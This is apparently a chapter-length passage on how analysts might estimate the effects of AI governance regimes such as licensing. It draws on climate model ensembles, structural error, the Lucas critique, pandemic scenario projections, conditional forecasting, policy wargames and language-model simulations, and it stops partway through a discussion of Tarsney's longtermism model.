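Researchers have proposed various measures of how independent climate models are. Harris's *Conceptualizing uncertainty*, a thesis on the climate panel's reports, examines how far these measures help in deciding how much weight to give agreement between models. Independence is hard to measure because two accurate models will also resemble each other, simply because both are close to the truth.

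Models of AI governance would probably be even more alike than climate models. A few research groups would build them, and if an influential early model had two countries and no relocation, many later models might too.

### What shared errors do to an average

Suppose M models each estimate the effect of licensing. Their errors have an average of zero and a standard deviation of s, and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of the errors is made up of M variances of s² and M(M − 1) covariances of ρs². Dividing by M² gives the variance of the average:

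Var = s² · (1 + (M − 1)ρ) / M

With s = 5 percentage points, the standard deviation of the average error is as follows.

| Number of models | Error if the models are independent (ρ = 0) | Error if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 points | 5.0 points |
| 5 | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 3.6 |

With ρ = 0.5, averaging more models cannot reduce the error below 3.5 points (s√ρ). Averaging twenty such models reduces the error slightly less than averaging two independent ones. The effect of licensing in the invented example is also 3.5 points, so its sign would still be uncertain even after averaging a hundred models.

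Worse, the analyst can't detect the shared error from how much the models disagree, because it moves all their estimates in the same direction. With these numbers, the estimates of 20 models would typically have a standard deviation of about 3.5 points around their own average. An analyst who treated them as independent would divide by √20 and get a standard error of 0.8. If the average was −3.5, the analyst would report a 95% interval from about −5.1 to −1.9, and licensing would seem almost certain to help. The correct interval, which accounts for the shared error, runs from −10.6 to +3.6.

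Climate scientists can estimate shared errors by comparing their models with measurements. Nobody has measurements of AI catastrophes, so s and ρ would have to come from judgement as well.

### When errors cancel

The calculation so far concerns errors in the effect itself. Models can estimate the difference in risk between the two worlds accurately even if their estimates of the risk in each world are much worse. If every model overstates the risk by 5 points both with and without licensing, the errors cancel when we subtract one risk from the other.

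Let t be the standard deviation of the error in each of the two average risks, and r the correlation between those errors. The error in the difference then has a standard deviation of

t · √(2(1 − r))

If t is 3.6 points and r is 0.9, the error in the effect is 1.6 points. If r is 0.5, the error is 3.6 points, the same as for either risk alone. If r is zero, subtracting one risk from the other raises the error to 5.1 points.

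Errors that multiply every risk by the same factor change the size of the estimated effect but not its sign. Errors about something that happens only under licensing don't cancel, and they can change the sign. Suppose 20 models all set d to 0.4 and leave out relocation. They will all estimate an effect of −5.4 points, but if 30% of development would move abroad, the true effect is +0.3. Even a perfect model of the world without licensing would not correct this error.

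Supporters of licensing could have the opposite complaint. If every model leaves out a benefit that exists only under licensing, such as inspectors who find a fault at one company and warn the others, the average will understate what licensing achieves. The mechanisms most worth checking are therefore those that licensing would create or remove.

### The models that warmed too fast

For a long time, climate scientists usually gave each model in an ensemble equal weight, though they knew this had problems. In its fifth report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, took a range that covered 90% of the models' results and called it only "likely" to contain the real warming. The IPCC defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66%.

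Giving every climate model equal weight became harder to defend with the models used for the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report (2021). Their climate sensitivities ranged from 1.8 to 5.6°C. The IPCC used evidence from physical processes, past warming and ancient climates to estimate a very likely range of 2 to 5°C, so some of the models were implausibly sensitive. Including them in a simple average would have biased the warming projections upward.

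The IPCC therefore stopped using the simple average for global temperature. It combined projections that researchers had adjusted to fit the warming observed so far with results from a much simpler climate model, tuned to the IPCC's estimate of sensitivity. The oversensitive models remained useful for other purposes. For example, scientists can describe regional changes by comparing all the models at 2°C of global warming, whatever year each one reaches it.

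This seems clearly better than weighting the models equally, but it relied on a kind of evidence that AI governance mostly lacks. In 2005, researchers could not distinguish the sensitive models from the others by how well they matched the present climate. They needed evidence of how the climate had responded to change. Similarly, a model that reproduces the number of AI incidents in 2026 may still be wrong about how licensing would change that number. Testing how well the model predicted the response to an actual rule change, such as the EU's, would be more informative, although the test would cover a few years rather than thirty.

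### How much damage a small structural error can do

Weighting helps if some of the models are nearly right. But Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) argue in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* that if a nonlinear model has even a slight structural error, its probabilities may be no use for making decisions.

Their example is a pond of fish. Let r be the density of fish as a fraction of the most the pond can hold. One forecaster, the "Freshman", believes that next week's density will be

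4r(1 − r)

The true rule is slightly different:

(1 − ε) · 4r(1 − r) + ε · (16/5) · r(1 − 2r² + r³), with ε = 0.1

The two rules never differ by more than 0.005 in a single week. Another forecaster, the "Senior Apprentice", knows the true rule. Neither forecaster can measure today's density exactly, so both start from the same 1,024 possible values, and each applies their own rule to every value.

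The system is chaotic, so the Senior Apprentice can't predict the exact number of fish, but her probabilities are as good as her measurements allow. The Freshman's probabilities are close to hers after four weeks. After eight weeks the two distributions hardly overlap, and he assigns high probability to densities that will not occur. When the team repeated the experiment from 2,048 random starting points, his eight-week probabilities matched hers in only about a quarter of cases, and in almost half they were about as wrong as in the first experiment.

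Even the four-week forecasts were not good enough to set betting odds. In a further simulation, the Freshman opened a casino that offered odds based on them. Nine gamblers, who had no more information than he did, each followed a simple rule, such as always betting on outcomes to which he gave a probability between 1/16 and 1/8. After 2,500 rounds, seven of the nine had at least ten times their original money. The team then gave 2,048 such casinos £1 million each, and all went bankrupt within about 40 rounds.

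People call this the hawkmoth effect, by analogy with the butterfly effect, though *Climate modelling and structural stability* notes that the literature sometimes uses the name loosely. Frigg and colleagues think it is worse than the butterfly effect because forecasters can use a probability distribution when they are unsure of the starting state, but have no comparable protection against a wrong equation. They conclude that anyone who uses a nonlinear model for prediction should have to show that it is structurally stable, meaning roughly that a small change in its equations changes its behaviour only a little. They acknowledge that they have plausible arguments but no rigorous proof that probabilities generally go wrong in models without this property.

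Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg, in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (2017), accept that model error sometimes ruins forecasts faster than ordinary chaos does, but question how common this is. Their main point is that structural instability is distinct from chaos. In a chaotic system, almost any small difference in the starting state soon grows large. A system is structurally unstable if even one kind of small change to its equations would alter the overall pattern of its behaviour, even if that change is unusual or takes a very long time to matter. So a model could be structurally unstable and still give good forecasts despite the errors it is likely to contain.

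They also argue that the error in the pond is not small, and a rough calculation supports them. Under the Freshman's rule, small differences double each week on average, so a difference of 0.005 would grow to cover the whole range of possible densities in about eight weeks, which is just when his forecasts fail. They think modellers must examine the effects of structural error case by case. In *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, Frigg and Smith (2022) reply that these criticisms fail, and restate their claim as one about structurally unstable models.

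Nabergall and his co-authors seem right that one pond can't show that most nonlinear models behave like it. But this is little reassurance about models of AI governance, which are likely to have errors much larger than 0.005, such as leaving out a second country.

In the pond example, the two forecasters' distributions look alike again after 16 and 32 weeks, because both have spread out towards the system's long-run pattern. Someone who wanted only long-run averages could have used the wrong rule safely. Frigg and colleagues warn that this won't happen in every system, because similar equations need not have similar long-run patterns. An analyst can at least test for the problem by changing an equation, running both worlds again and checking whether licensing still has an effect of the same sign.

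### Rules that change behaviour

A new policy can make the equations used to predict its effects inaccurate. The economist Robert Lucas made this argument in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976), and economists now call it the Lucas critique. Governments were using large statistical models fitted to past data to predict what new policies would do. Lucas objected that the equations in these models described how people behaved under the old policies. A new policy changes what people expect, and therefore how they behave.

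One of Lucas's examples was a tax credit for investment. A company that expects the credit to end next year will hurry to buy machines now, but it has no reason to hurry if it expects the credit to last. Economists who fit an equation to data from a period of temporary credits will therefore overestimate the rush that a permanent credit would cause. Lucas added that such a model might still forecast well from quarter to quarter, as long as policy stayed the same, so accurate forecasts are poor evidence that a model can compare policies.

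Incident reports could mislead an analyst of AI licensing in the same way. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that under voluntary commitments companies report ten near misses for every serious accident. Under licensing, reporting a near miss can delay approval of the next product, so companies start to report only four per serious accident. An analyst who still divides by ten will conclude that accidents have fallen by 60%, even if they haven't fallen. If the licensing law protects companies that report, they could report twenty, and the same analyst would conclude that accidents had doubled.

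Lucas proposed modelling people's aims and constraints, which a policy is less likely to change, and predicting their behaviour from those. For licensing, the analyst would replace the fixed ratio with a description of what a company gains and loses by reporting. This is an improvement if the description is right, but it requires assumptions about how well companies foresee the regulator's decisions and how much they care about their reputation. Those assumptions are hard to check before any regulator exists.

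The critique also gives analysts less reason to expect errors to cancel when they compare two regimes. A relation fitted under voluntary commitments may be accurate for a world where those commitments continue but wrong for a world with licensing, so the error remains in the estimated difference between the two worlds.

### A test during the pandemic

Epidemiologists have compared a multi-model ensemble's projections under different policy scenarios with what happened. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response under uncertainty*, assess a project that projected COVID-19 cases, hospital admissions and deaths up to a year ahead. The project released 14 rounds of projections between February 2021 and November 2022. Four to nine teams contributed to each round, each using its own model.

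Nearly every round had four scenarios, which combined two possibilities for one uncertain factor with two for another. For example, vaccination might be high or low, and a new variant might spread more or less easily. Every team projected the outcomes of each scenario, and the organisers combined the projections.

The Hub had to choose how to average its models' projections. Suppose one model projects 900 to 1,100 admissions and another projects 1,900 to 2,100. Averaging the ends of the ranges gives 1,400 to 1,600, a range that is unlikely under both models. A linear opinion pool averages the probabilities instead, so it gives about half the probability to each model's range and almost none to the gap between them. Averaging the ends makes sense if the models are imperfect estimates of the same thing, and pooling makes sense if they represent rival hypotheses about the world. From the fourth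 round, the Hub used a linear opinion pool that left out the highest and lowest values.

This ensemble was more reliable than any single model. It had the best score in 19 of 42 comparisons and was among the top three in 39. Its 95% intervals contained the real number of cases 79% of the time, compared with 40% for the typical single model. Results for admissions and deaths were similar. The paper's abstract calls the ensemble's coverage "near target levels", which is generous, since the real number fell outside the interval about four times as often as it should have. Combining the models corrected much of their overconfidence but left a good part of it.

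A projection can fail because the scenario didn't happen or because the model was wrong about what would follow. If someone projects the risk under a patchwork of state AI laws and Congress then pre-empts them, the projection has a scenario error. If the patchwork survives but prevents fewer accidents than the model predicted, the error is in the model.

To separate errors in the models from errors in the scenario assumptions, Howerton and colleagues looked for "plausible scenario-weeks", when a scenario's assumptions were close to what happened. They first excluded every week after an unforeseen variant had become dominant, which cut short half of the 14 rounds, after 22 weeks on average. For the remaining weeks, they chose the scenarios closest to the actual vaccination rates and variants. Errors in those weeks should come mostly from the models.

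The separation was only partly successful. If the models were well calibrated, they should have done best in the plausible scenario-weeks, but they did so in only 24 of 42 comparisons. In some of the others, the ensemble was right for the wrong reasons. There were also no suitable data for checking the scenarios closest to regulation, which were those about measures such as distancing.

The rounds on the Delta variant show that projections can be wrong even when the assumptions are good. The scenarios covered Delta's true transmissibility, yet the ensemble failed to predict the timing or size of the wave. The paper suggests several causes, including vaccine protection that faded unexpectedly fast and changes in people's behaviour after cases fell in early summer. In a later round, some models gave very different results depending on how immunity declined, even with the same average duration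 and minimum level of protection. The ensemble also predicted only 24% of the periods in which cases, admissions or deaths were rising.

Its projections still scored better than simply assuming that current levels would continue, by 46% for cases and 58% for deaths. They scored worse than forecasts made only four weeks ahead, but those forecasts could draw on more recent data.

Two of the rounds informed the 2022 decision to recommend new booster vaccines for a wide range of ages. The difference between a scenario with the boosters and one without them mattered for that decision. Howerton and colleagues say they did not try to assess how well the Hub estimated such differences. Checking the projections against hospital records would not have been enough to assess them. Suppose a model projected 100,000 admissions with boosters, and exactly that many occurred. The same model might have projected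 110,000 admissions without boosters, or 200,000, and the records would be the same in either case.

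## Conditional forecasts, repeated games and language-model simulations

Analysts who lack a trustworthy model of AI politics can instead ask people what would happen. Forecasters can estimate the probability of an outcome with and without a policy, and policymakers can act out a crisis in a tabletop exercise. More recently, researchers have prompted language models to describe a policy's possible consequences.

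### Why a pause can look dangerous

A conditional forecast is a probability for an outcome given that some event occurs. Suppose a forecaster gives a 24% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2060 if governments pause frontier AI development in the 2030s, and about 10% if they don't. If governments are more likely to act when AI looks alarming, the 14-point difference is a misleading estimate of how much risk a pause would add, as in the earlier comparison of worlds with and without licensing.

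The next table uses invented numbers to describe 10,000 equally likely histories. Alarming evidence about AI emerges in a quarter of them. Governments pause in 60% of those histories and in only 4% of the others.

| Evidence about AI | Governments' choice | Histories | Catastrophes | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming | Pause | 1,500 | 420 | 28% |
| Alarming | No pause | 1,000 | 360 | 36% |
| Reassuring | Pause | 300 | 12 | 4% |
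| Reassuring | No pause | 7,200 | 432 | 6% |

A pause lowers the risk of catastrophe whatever the evidence. But most pauses happen in histories with alarming evidence, so catastrophe is more common in histories with a pause (432 of 1,800, or 24%) than in those without one (792 of 8,200, or 9.7%). The risk would be 10% if governments paused in all 10,000 histories and 13.5% if they paused in none, so a pause lowers the risk by an average of 3.5 percentage points.

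Conditional prediction markets have the same problem. In these markets, people bet on what will happen if there is a pause, and get their money back if there isn't one. Ignoring interest and the difficulty of collecting after a catastrophe, a well-informed trader would pay about 24 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if a catastrophe follows a pause. Attracting more traders would bring the price closer to 24 cents, even though the risk from imposing a pause is 10%.

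Selection can also make conditional forecasts understate danger. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, proposes that an outside agency build AI forecasters with read-only access to every frontier developer's code, training runs and research notes. The forecasters would estimate, for example, the probability of a biological disaster within a year given deployment, and regulators would use the estimates as a trigger for regulation. But if developers release only the models they trust, the probability given deployment could be low because the dangerous models stay in the laboratory. A regulator needs to know what would happen if a company released a particular model, regardless of the company's own doubts about it.

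### Asking a better question

Robin Hanson, an economist who proposed choosing policies with conditional markets, has suggested one remedy, which is to make some of the decisions at random. Suppose governments let a lottery decide in 5% of cases, and the lottery orders a pause half the time. The draw doesn't depend on the evidence, so the risk is 10% given a pause ordered by the lottery and 13.5% given a lottery decision against one. Forecasters have to condition on the lottery having made the decision. If they pool all pauses, the risk given a pause is still about 22%, because governments would have chosen most of those pauses themselves.

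Governments are unlikely to let a lottery decide whether to pause frontier AI, and if traders doubt that a government would follow the draw, market prices won't reflect a random decision. The market would also have to cancel 95% of its bets, and the rest wouldn't pay out until 2060. At 4% interest, a dollar paid then is worth about 27 cents today. Traders would therefore have to bet on nearer events, such as accidents in the next five years.

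Researchers can also ask directly about an intervention's effects. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) did this in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Their final sample included 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy professionals and 38 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments). Respondents estimated the effects of six policies, including retraining for displaced workers and a universal basic income. The researchers told them to consider each policy in isolation and ignore the conditions under which the government might adopt it. The baseline was a world with none of the six policies.

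The median economist expected the retraining programme to raise annual economic growth in 2030 by 0.1 percentage points and labour force participation by 0.5 points. The median economist expected the basic income to have no effect on growth and to lower participation by 2 points.

An ordinary conditional forecast would probably have given a different answer. Many respondents thought that rapid AI progress would make such policies more likely in the long term, and some thought it would make a basic income inevitable. Economists also expected rapid progress to lower labor force participation to 55% by 2050. In a forecast of participation given a basic income, some of the jobs lost to machines would therefore have looked like an effect of the policy.

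Nobody can score the answers to these questions, since no one would see participation both with and without a basic income. Karger and his colleagues instead offered prizes for the best written reasoning. This is a sensible substitute, but persuasive reasoning can still be wrong. It is also hard to check whether respondents ignored the reasons for adopting a policy.

Forecasters can also condition on common causes, which are things that affect both the policy and the outcome. In the table, a forecaster could compare a pause with no pause separately for alarming and reassuring evidence. The differences are −8 and −2 points respectively, and weighting them by one quarter and three quarters gives the correct −3.5.

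This works only if forecasters can describe the common cause accurately. Suppose governments respond to the true state of the evidence, but forecasters condition on a published safety test that is right 80% of the time. A pause then appears to add about 10.1 points of risk when the test result is alarming and 10.3 when it is reassuring. Conditioning on the test removes less than a third of the original 14.3-point apparent increase, and the estimated effect still has the wrong sign.

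Conditioning on too much is also a mistake. If a pause works by reducing the number of dangerous systems in use in 2035, forecasts that hold this number fixed will miss much of its benefit.

### Forecasts of safeguards and restrictions

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* comes close to conditioning on a common cause. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus.

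The experts then estimated the risk in the same scenario with safeguards. AI companies would keep frontier models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety rules), and suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA would have to screen customers and orders. With these measures, the median estimate fell to 0.4%, removing about nine tenths of the risk that AI had added.

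AI is equally capable in both versions of the scenario, so the safeguards can't be a sign of how capable it is, but they could still be a sign of other differences. A world in which the major economies all require screening by 2028 may have unusually competent governments, or it may have suffered an attack. The estimate is therefore more credible than a simple comparison of worlds with and without screening, but it doesn't isolate the effect of screening.

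The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) compares two speeds of AI progress rather than two policies. The median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 if progress by 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. A catastrophe here means that more than a tenth of the people alive die within five years. The institute says such comparisons "partially" identify the added risk from rapid progress. That qualification is right because worlds with rapid progress might also have fiercer competition or different laws. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to bring protective rules before a catastrophe on that scale, which is one way danger can lead to new policy.

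Forecasts about politics can be useful even when they don't estimate effects. In the same survey, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. An analyst could use a similar forecast as the weight on the later, stricter regime in the invented example, if it were conditional on Congress not adopting licensing first.

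The answer to such a question can be checked, but it depends heavily on the definition used. The June 2026 suspension of access to Anthropic's models came two days after the survey closed, and the Forecasting Research Institute did not count it because the models had already been released.

### Forecasting records over decades

Few studies have measured how accurate forecasts are over decades. Philip Tetlock and three colleagues published one in 2023, which scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on the border questions. The team deliberately chose subjects that change slowly, so the results are only weakly encouraging for forecasts about AI.

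Hadshar describes a newer source, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked through four stages of forecasting and debate between June and October 2022. When the institute scored the tournament's short-range questions in 2025, the two groups had been about equally accurate overall, but both had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given 8.6%, but a system reached it that July. People who did well on the short-range questions were not consistently more or less worried about the long run, so we can't use the scores to decide whose estimate for 2100 to trust.

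The participants in the biorisk study made a similar mistake. Most of them didn't expect AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model could already do so by April 2025. Forecasters who misjudge when a danger will arrive may also misjudge which rules will be in place by then.

A good record of long-range forecasts would still reveal little about the effects of policies. Someone could have correctly predicted in 1988 that few countries would build nuclear weapons over the next 25 years without knowing whether the Non-Proliferation Treaty was the reason.

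Even the total risk is hard to test with a single outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. If 2100 arrives without such a catastrophe, the evidence would favour the sceptics by only about 1.25 to 1 (the 99.88% probability they gave that outcome divided by the concerned group's 80%).

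The estimates for licensing are much closer together. If licensing is in force and no catastrophe happens by 2060, that outcome would favour a 10% estimate of the risk over a 13.5% estimate by only 1.04 to 1.

### Games that organisers run many times

A repeated game here means an exercise that organisers run many times with different groups, whereas in game theory the same players meet repeatedly. Girven describes Infinite Potential, a series of these exercises by the research organisation RAND about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. RAND ran 52 sessions in a year, each based on one of nine crisis scenarios. Each session lasted two hours, and together they took more than 1,400 player hours, so the average session had about 13 players.

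In the scenario "Two Moonshots", China announces a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within twelve months, while an American company claims to have reached it already and asks Washington for support. RAND ran this scenario six times. Needs that came up across the sessions included credible ways to verify the company's claim, faster analysis of AI threats and the ability to act quickly.

Six sessions are too few to estimate precisely how often an outcome would occur. Even if the groups were a random sample of all possible groups of policymakers, a result that occurred in all six would be consistent with a true frequency as low as 54%, using a standard 95% interval. The groups weren't a random sample, and they differed in much more than the tiny details that separate runs in a climate ensemble. Each brought different knowledge, personalities and relationships, so if two sessions end differently,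 there is no obvious way to tell which of these differences was responsible.

RAND says its sessions aim to prepare participants rather than predict events, and they suit that purpose well. Someone who has already tried to decide how to respond to an unverified claim of AGI will probably ask better questions when a real claim arrives. To estimate the effect of a governance regime, the organisers would also have to vary the regime while holding the scenario fixed.

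*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) presents lessons that facilitators drew from 43 games of Intelligence Rising played between September 2020 and July 2024. Players usually form four teams, two for governments and two for technology companies. In each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions, such as negotiating a treaty or stealing a rival's research, and decides how to spend its AI research budget. The facilitator then works out what happens.

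Companies often raced one another and stressed safety to governments while neglecting it internally. American companies tended to side with the United States and Chinese companies with China. Teams often found it hard to cooperate unless governments intervened. Good endings almost always required coordination between competitors.

The three facilitators, who helped design the game and are among the paper's authors, strongly influenced these results. They had to decide on the spot, for example, how a nationalisation turned out or how safe an advanced AI system was, and the safety decision could determine whether the world survived. This is like letting a programmer choose the outcome of each run of a computer model after watching the rest of it. Gruetzemacher and his colleagues acknowledge that facilitators pushed the stories in particular directions, both explicitly and implicitly.

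The players were also atypical. Groups mostly heard about the game by word of mouth, and at least 39 of the 43 games included someone with expert knowledge of AI or its governance. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to be unusually concerned about AI risk. Twenty-one games were in the UK, seven were in the United States, and none of the in-person games was in China. The Chinese team's behaviour is therefore mostly evidence of how Western players imagine Chinese leaders.

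Incomplete records also limit the evidence, since facilitators filled in a form after only 17 of the games. For the study, the three facilitators each wrote down the patterns they remembered, then sorted them together. They had been exchanging lessons for years, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues warn that the facilitators' reflections are not independent.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three facilitators ran a third of the 43 games, and that the outcomes of any two games with the same facilitator have a correlation of 0.3 (an invented figure). By the formula used for models with correlated errors, the 43 games would contain about as much information as nine independent ones. Any bias that all three facilitators share would remain even after thousands of games.

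Organisers could make a game more like an experiment by randomly assigning groups to play with or without a licensing regime. They would also need to fix the scenario and scoring rules in advance. If teams reached a safety agreement in 60% of games with licensing and 30% without, detecting the difference would take about 40 games of each kind by the usual sample-size formula. That total of 80 is more than either RAND or Intelligence Rising had run. The result would be useful for understanding how such players respond to licensing in that game, but it would not measure the risk of catastrophe by 2060.

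Games are more useful for finding mechanisms that are missing from an analyst's model. One of the most common events in Intelligence Rising was the theft of AI model weights (the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves) or of secret algorithms. An analyst whose model of licensing omits espionage should probably add it, even if they can't use the games to estimate how much to include.

### Policies in rewritten stories

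Language models can produce far more imagined futures than groups of people can. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) used language models to search for policies against three harms from AI in the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. The study used three short stories about each harm, which GPT-4, an earlier model, had written and set in the United States about five years ahead.

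Members of the public had already suggested actions against these harms, such as making news publishers disclose their use of AI. There were 31 suggestions for political manipulation alone, which makes more than two billion possible combinations. For each combination it tried, the system worked as follows:

1. A language model rewrote the stories as if the chosen actions were in force.
2. A model rated how severe the harm was in the old and new stories, and how many people it affected.
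3. The system calculated a score from the drop in perceived harm, the estimated cost and the public's support for the actions.

In symbols, the score is

F = αM − βC + γD

where M is the perceived reduction in harm, C is the cost, D is the public's rating, and α, β and γ are weights that the user chooses. The researchers estimated the costs themselves. A genetic algorithm then searched for high scores by combining parts of the best sets of actions, changing a few at random and repeating.

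The recommendations depended heavily on the chosen weights. With equal weights, the system usually recommended one or two actions, and perceived severity fell by an average of 1.28 points on a five-point scale. When only harm reduction counted, it recommended 11 actions on average, for a drop of 1.76 points. Weighting harm and cost equally while ignoring public support gave almost as large a drop, 1.67 points, with about three actions. When cost had no weight, the system chose at least one action that the experts considered legally or technically impossible in two thirds of the runs.

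To check the model's ratings, Barnett and colleagues asked 109 people in the United States to rate 18 stories. The model's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.79 for severity, 0.71 for the number of people affected and 0.62 for plausibility. These are fairly good results, but 18 stories is a small test. If each story counts as one observation, the 95% interval for the severity correlation runs from about 0.52 to 0.92. In an older and larger set of ratings, people hardly agreed with one another, with a reliability of 0.07 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

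Barnett and colleagues state that they measure perceived rather than actual harm reduction. The check shows that the model can predict how people will rate a story, but not that the story is right about what the policy would do. The model introduces the policy's effect when it rewrites the story. If it tends to write that disclosure rules restore trust in the news, those rules will score well whether or not they would work.

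The method avoids one problem with conditional forecasts. The researchers impose the actions on the same starting story, so strict rules don't imply that AI was more dangerous to begin with. However, they compare the results with a story in which nobody takes any of the suggested actions, even though publishers and governments would probably take some of them anyway.

### Simulated politics and the public record

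In *GPS-BENCH*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) compare simulations with what governments and companies have done. They collected 1,233 laws, bills and other governance documents, and human annotators coded 679 cases from the evidence. Material from before 2024 was available for training, and the tests used cases from 2024 onwards. The simulations had to predict whether a measure would pass, which of 34 types of actor it would affect, and whether it would help or harm each of them.

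Predictions of whether a bill would pass were scored by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on bills that passed and the accuracy on bills that failed. A model given only the bill's text scored 0.80, while a simple rule based only on jurisdiction scored 0.86. When the model was also given the events that led up to the bill, it scored 0.89, a modest improvement on the simple rule.

Without special training, simulating each actor with a separate agent was less accurate than asking one model about all the actors at once. On the question of who gains and who loses, the single model scored 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while the separate agents scored 0.65, or 0.70 after three rounds of communication. The agents' conversations may help an analyst think of possible alliances, but their realism does not guarantee accurate predictions.

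Testing a language model on past politics is difficult because its training data may include the outcome. Le and colleagues found this contamination in one version that scored 0.96 on passage, so they report that score only as an upper bound. Their main model's training data ended in September 2021, which reduces the problem. But only three measures that failed after that date were suitable for a clean test of passage, far too few for a reliable score. They have therefore kept 68 dated predictions to check after the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

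GPS-Bench is a better test than asking whether a simulation sounds plausible, but it mostly tests things other than a regime's long-run effect. A correct prediction that a bill will pass could help set the weights on different versions of "no licensing". Predicting who gains or loses is closer to estimating an effect, but the benchmark scores only the direction, and the annotators had to judge that from the public record without seeing what would have happened if the measure had failed.

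### Why many outputs are not many runs

A researcher could ask one language model to write 10,000 histories with licensing and 10,000 without it. If 5% of the histories with licensing ended in catastrophe, the sampling error would be about 0.4 percentage points either way. The 5% would be a precise estimate of how often this model, with this prompt, writes such endings, but the real risk of catastrophe under licensing could be 1% or 30%.

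Each new story may involve fresh random choices, but all the stories depend on the same training data, model weights and instructions. Averaging them won't remove a mistaken assumption about China or Congress that appears in every story, just as averaging climate models won't remove errors that come from shared code.

In Le and colleagues' simulation of American export controls on advanced chips, for example, the agents formed 77 coalitions, none of which crossed the divide between the United States and China. An analyst who treated these as 77 independent observations would conclude that at most about 4% of coalitions cross it. When the researchers told the agents to reach across the divide, 37 of 72 coalitions did so. The researchers attribute the difference to the instruction.

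The spread among the stories also depends partly on the model's "temperature", a setting that controls how often it picks less likely words and that users can usually adjust. Raising the temperature makes the stories more varied without making the future any more uncertain. In a climate ensemble, by contrast, the spread comes from the simulated physics, although the physics may be wrong.

The same caution applies to the genetic algorithm. In Barnett and colleagues' study, 69% of the final policies against political manipulation required technology companies to be transparent about how they collect and use data. That figure doesn't mean the rule has a 69% chance of working. Every search used the same stories, and every search that counted harm reduction used the same model's ratings, so an error in the stories or ratings could make the rule appear in the results of many searches.

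Researchers can learn more by varying the instructions, using models from different developers, and reporting each set of results separately. Barnett and colleagues repeated some ratings with two Claude models. These gave lower scores than OpenAI's o3-mini, but the change in scores between the old and new stories did not differ significantly. This is some evidence that the choice of rating model mattered little. However, repeating the ratings doesn't test the rewriting, and models from different companies are trained on much of the same text. Abaluck's proposed evaluators would face the same difficulty, especially if they all ran on one frontier model.

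## Whether a regime's effects fade, persist or grow

The licensing estimates so far all stop in 2060. Two regimes could have the same effect by then even if the benefits of one disappeared in 2061 and those of the other lasted for thousands of years. To compare them, an analyst has to estimate how quickly later events would erase each regime's effects.

### Benefit divided by rate of erasure

Suppose a regime adds a benefit of D units a year, and later events wipe the benefit out for good at a rate of r a year. The probability that it still exists after t years is e^(−rt), so the expected total over all future time is

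∫₀^∞ D e^(−rt) dt = D / r

If D = 1, the total is 100 units when r is 1% a year and 10 units when r is 10%. Making a benefit last ten times as long therefore increases the total as much as making it ten times as large.

A study with a fixed end date misses much of this difference. Over T years, the total effect is D(1 − e^(−rT)) / r. For the 33 years from 2027 to 2060, the total is about 28 units when r is 1% and 9.6 when r is 10%, so the more durable regime looks only three times as good.

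A regime's benefit can be lost through repeal or because the world without the regime catches up. Suppose Congress would repeal a licensing law at a rate of 2% a year, and a Congress without one would adopt something equivalent at a rate of 3% a year. The difference between the worlds then fades at the combined rate of 5% a year, and the total benefit is 20 units. Counting only repeal would give 50. Halving the repeal rate would raise the total from 20 to just 25, because the other world would still be catching up.

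Benefits can also grow, for example if inspectors learn from experience or other countries copy the law. If the yearly benefit grows at a rate g below r, the total is D / (r − g). With r at 5% and g at 3%, the total is 50 units instead of 20. If g equals or exceeds r, the total has no limit, and the answer depends on the end date. Costs can grow in the same way, so an analyst who lets the benefits compound should ask whether lost innovation would compound too.

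### Tarsney's model

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney uses a similar calculation to examine whether effects in the far future are too hard to predict for longtermism to be right. Longtermism is the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on those effects.

He considers actions that try to put the world into a state S and keep it there. Their value depends on how much better S is than the alternative, how much the action raises the probability of S, how long S would last, and how long the alternative would have lasted. The action stops making a difference after the first "nullifying event", which either destroys S, as when a war wipes out civilization, or brings S about in a world that lacked it, as when another intelligent species evolves after humans die out.

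In the simpler of his two models, civilization stays on Earth, and the expected value of an action is

p · v · ∫₀^T e^(−rt) dt

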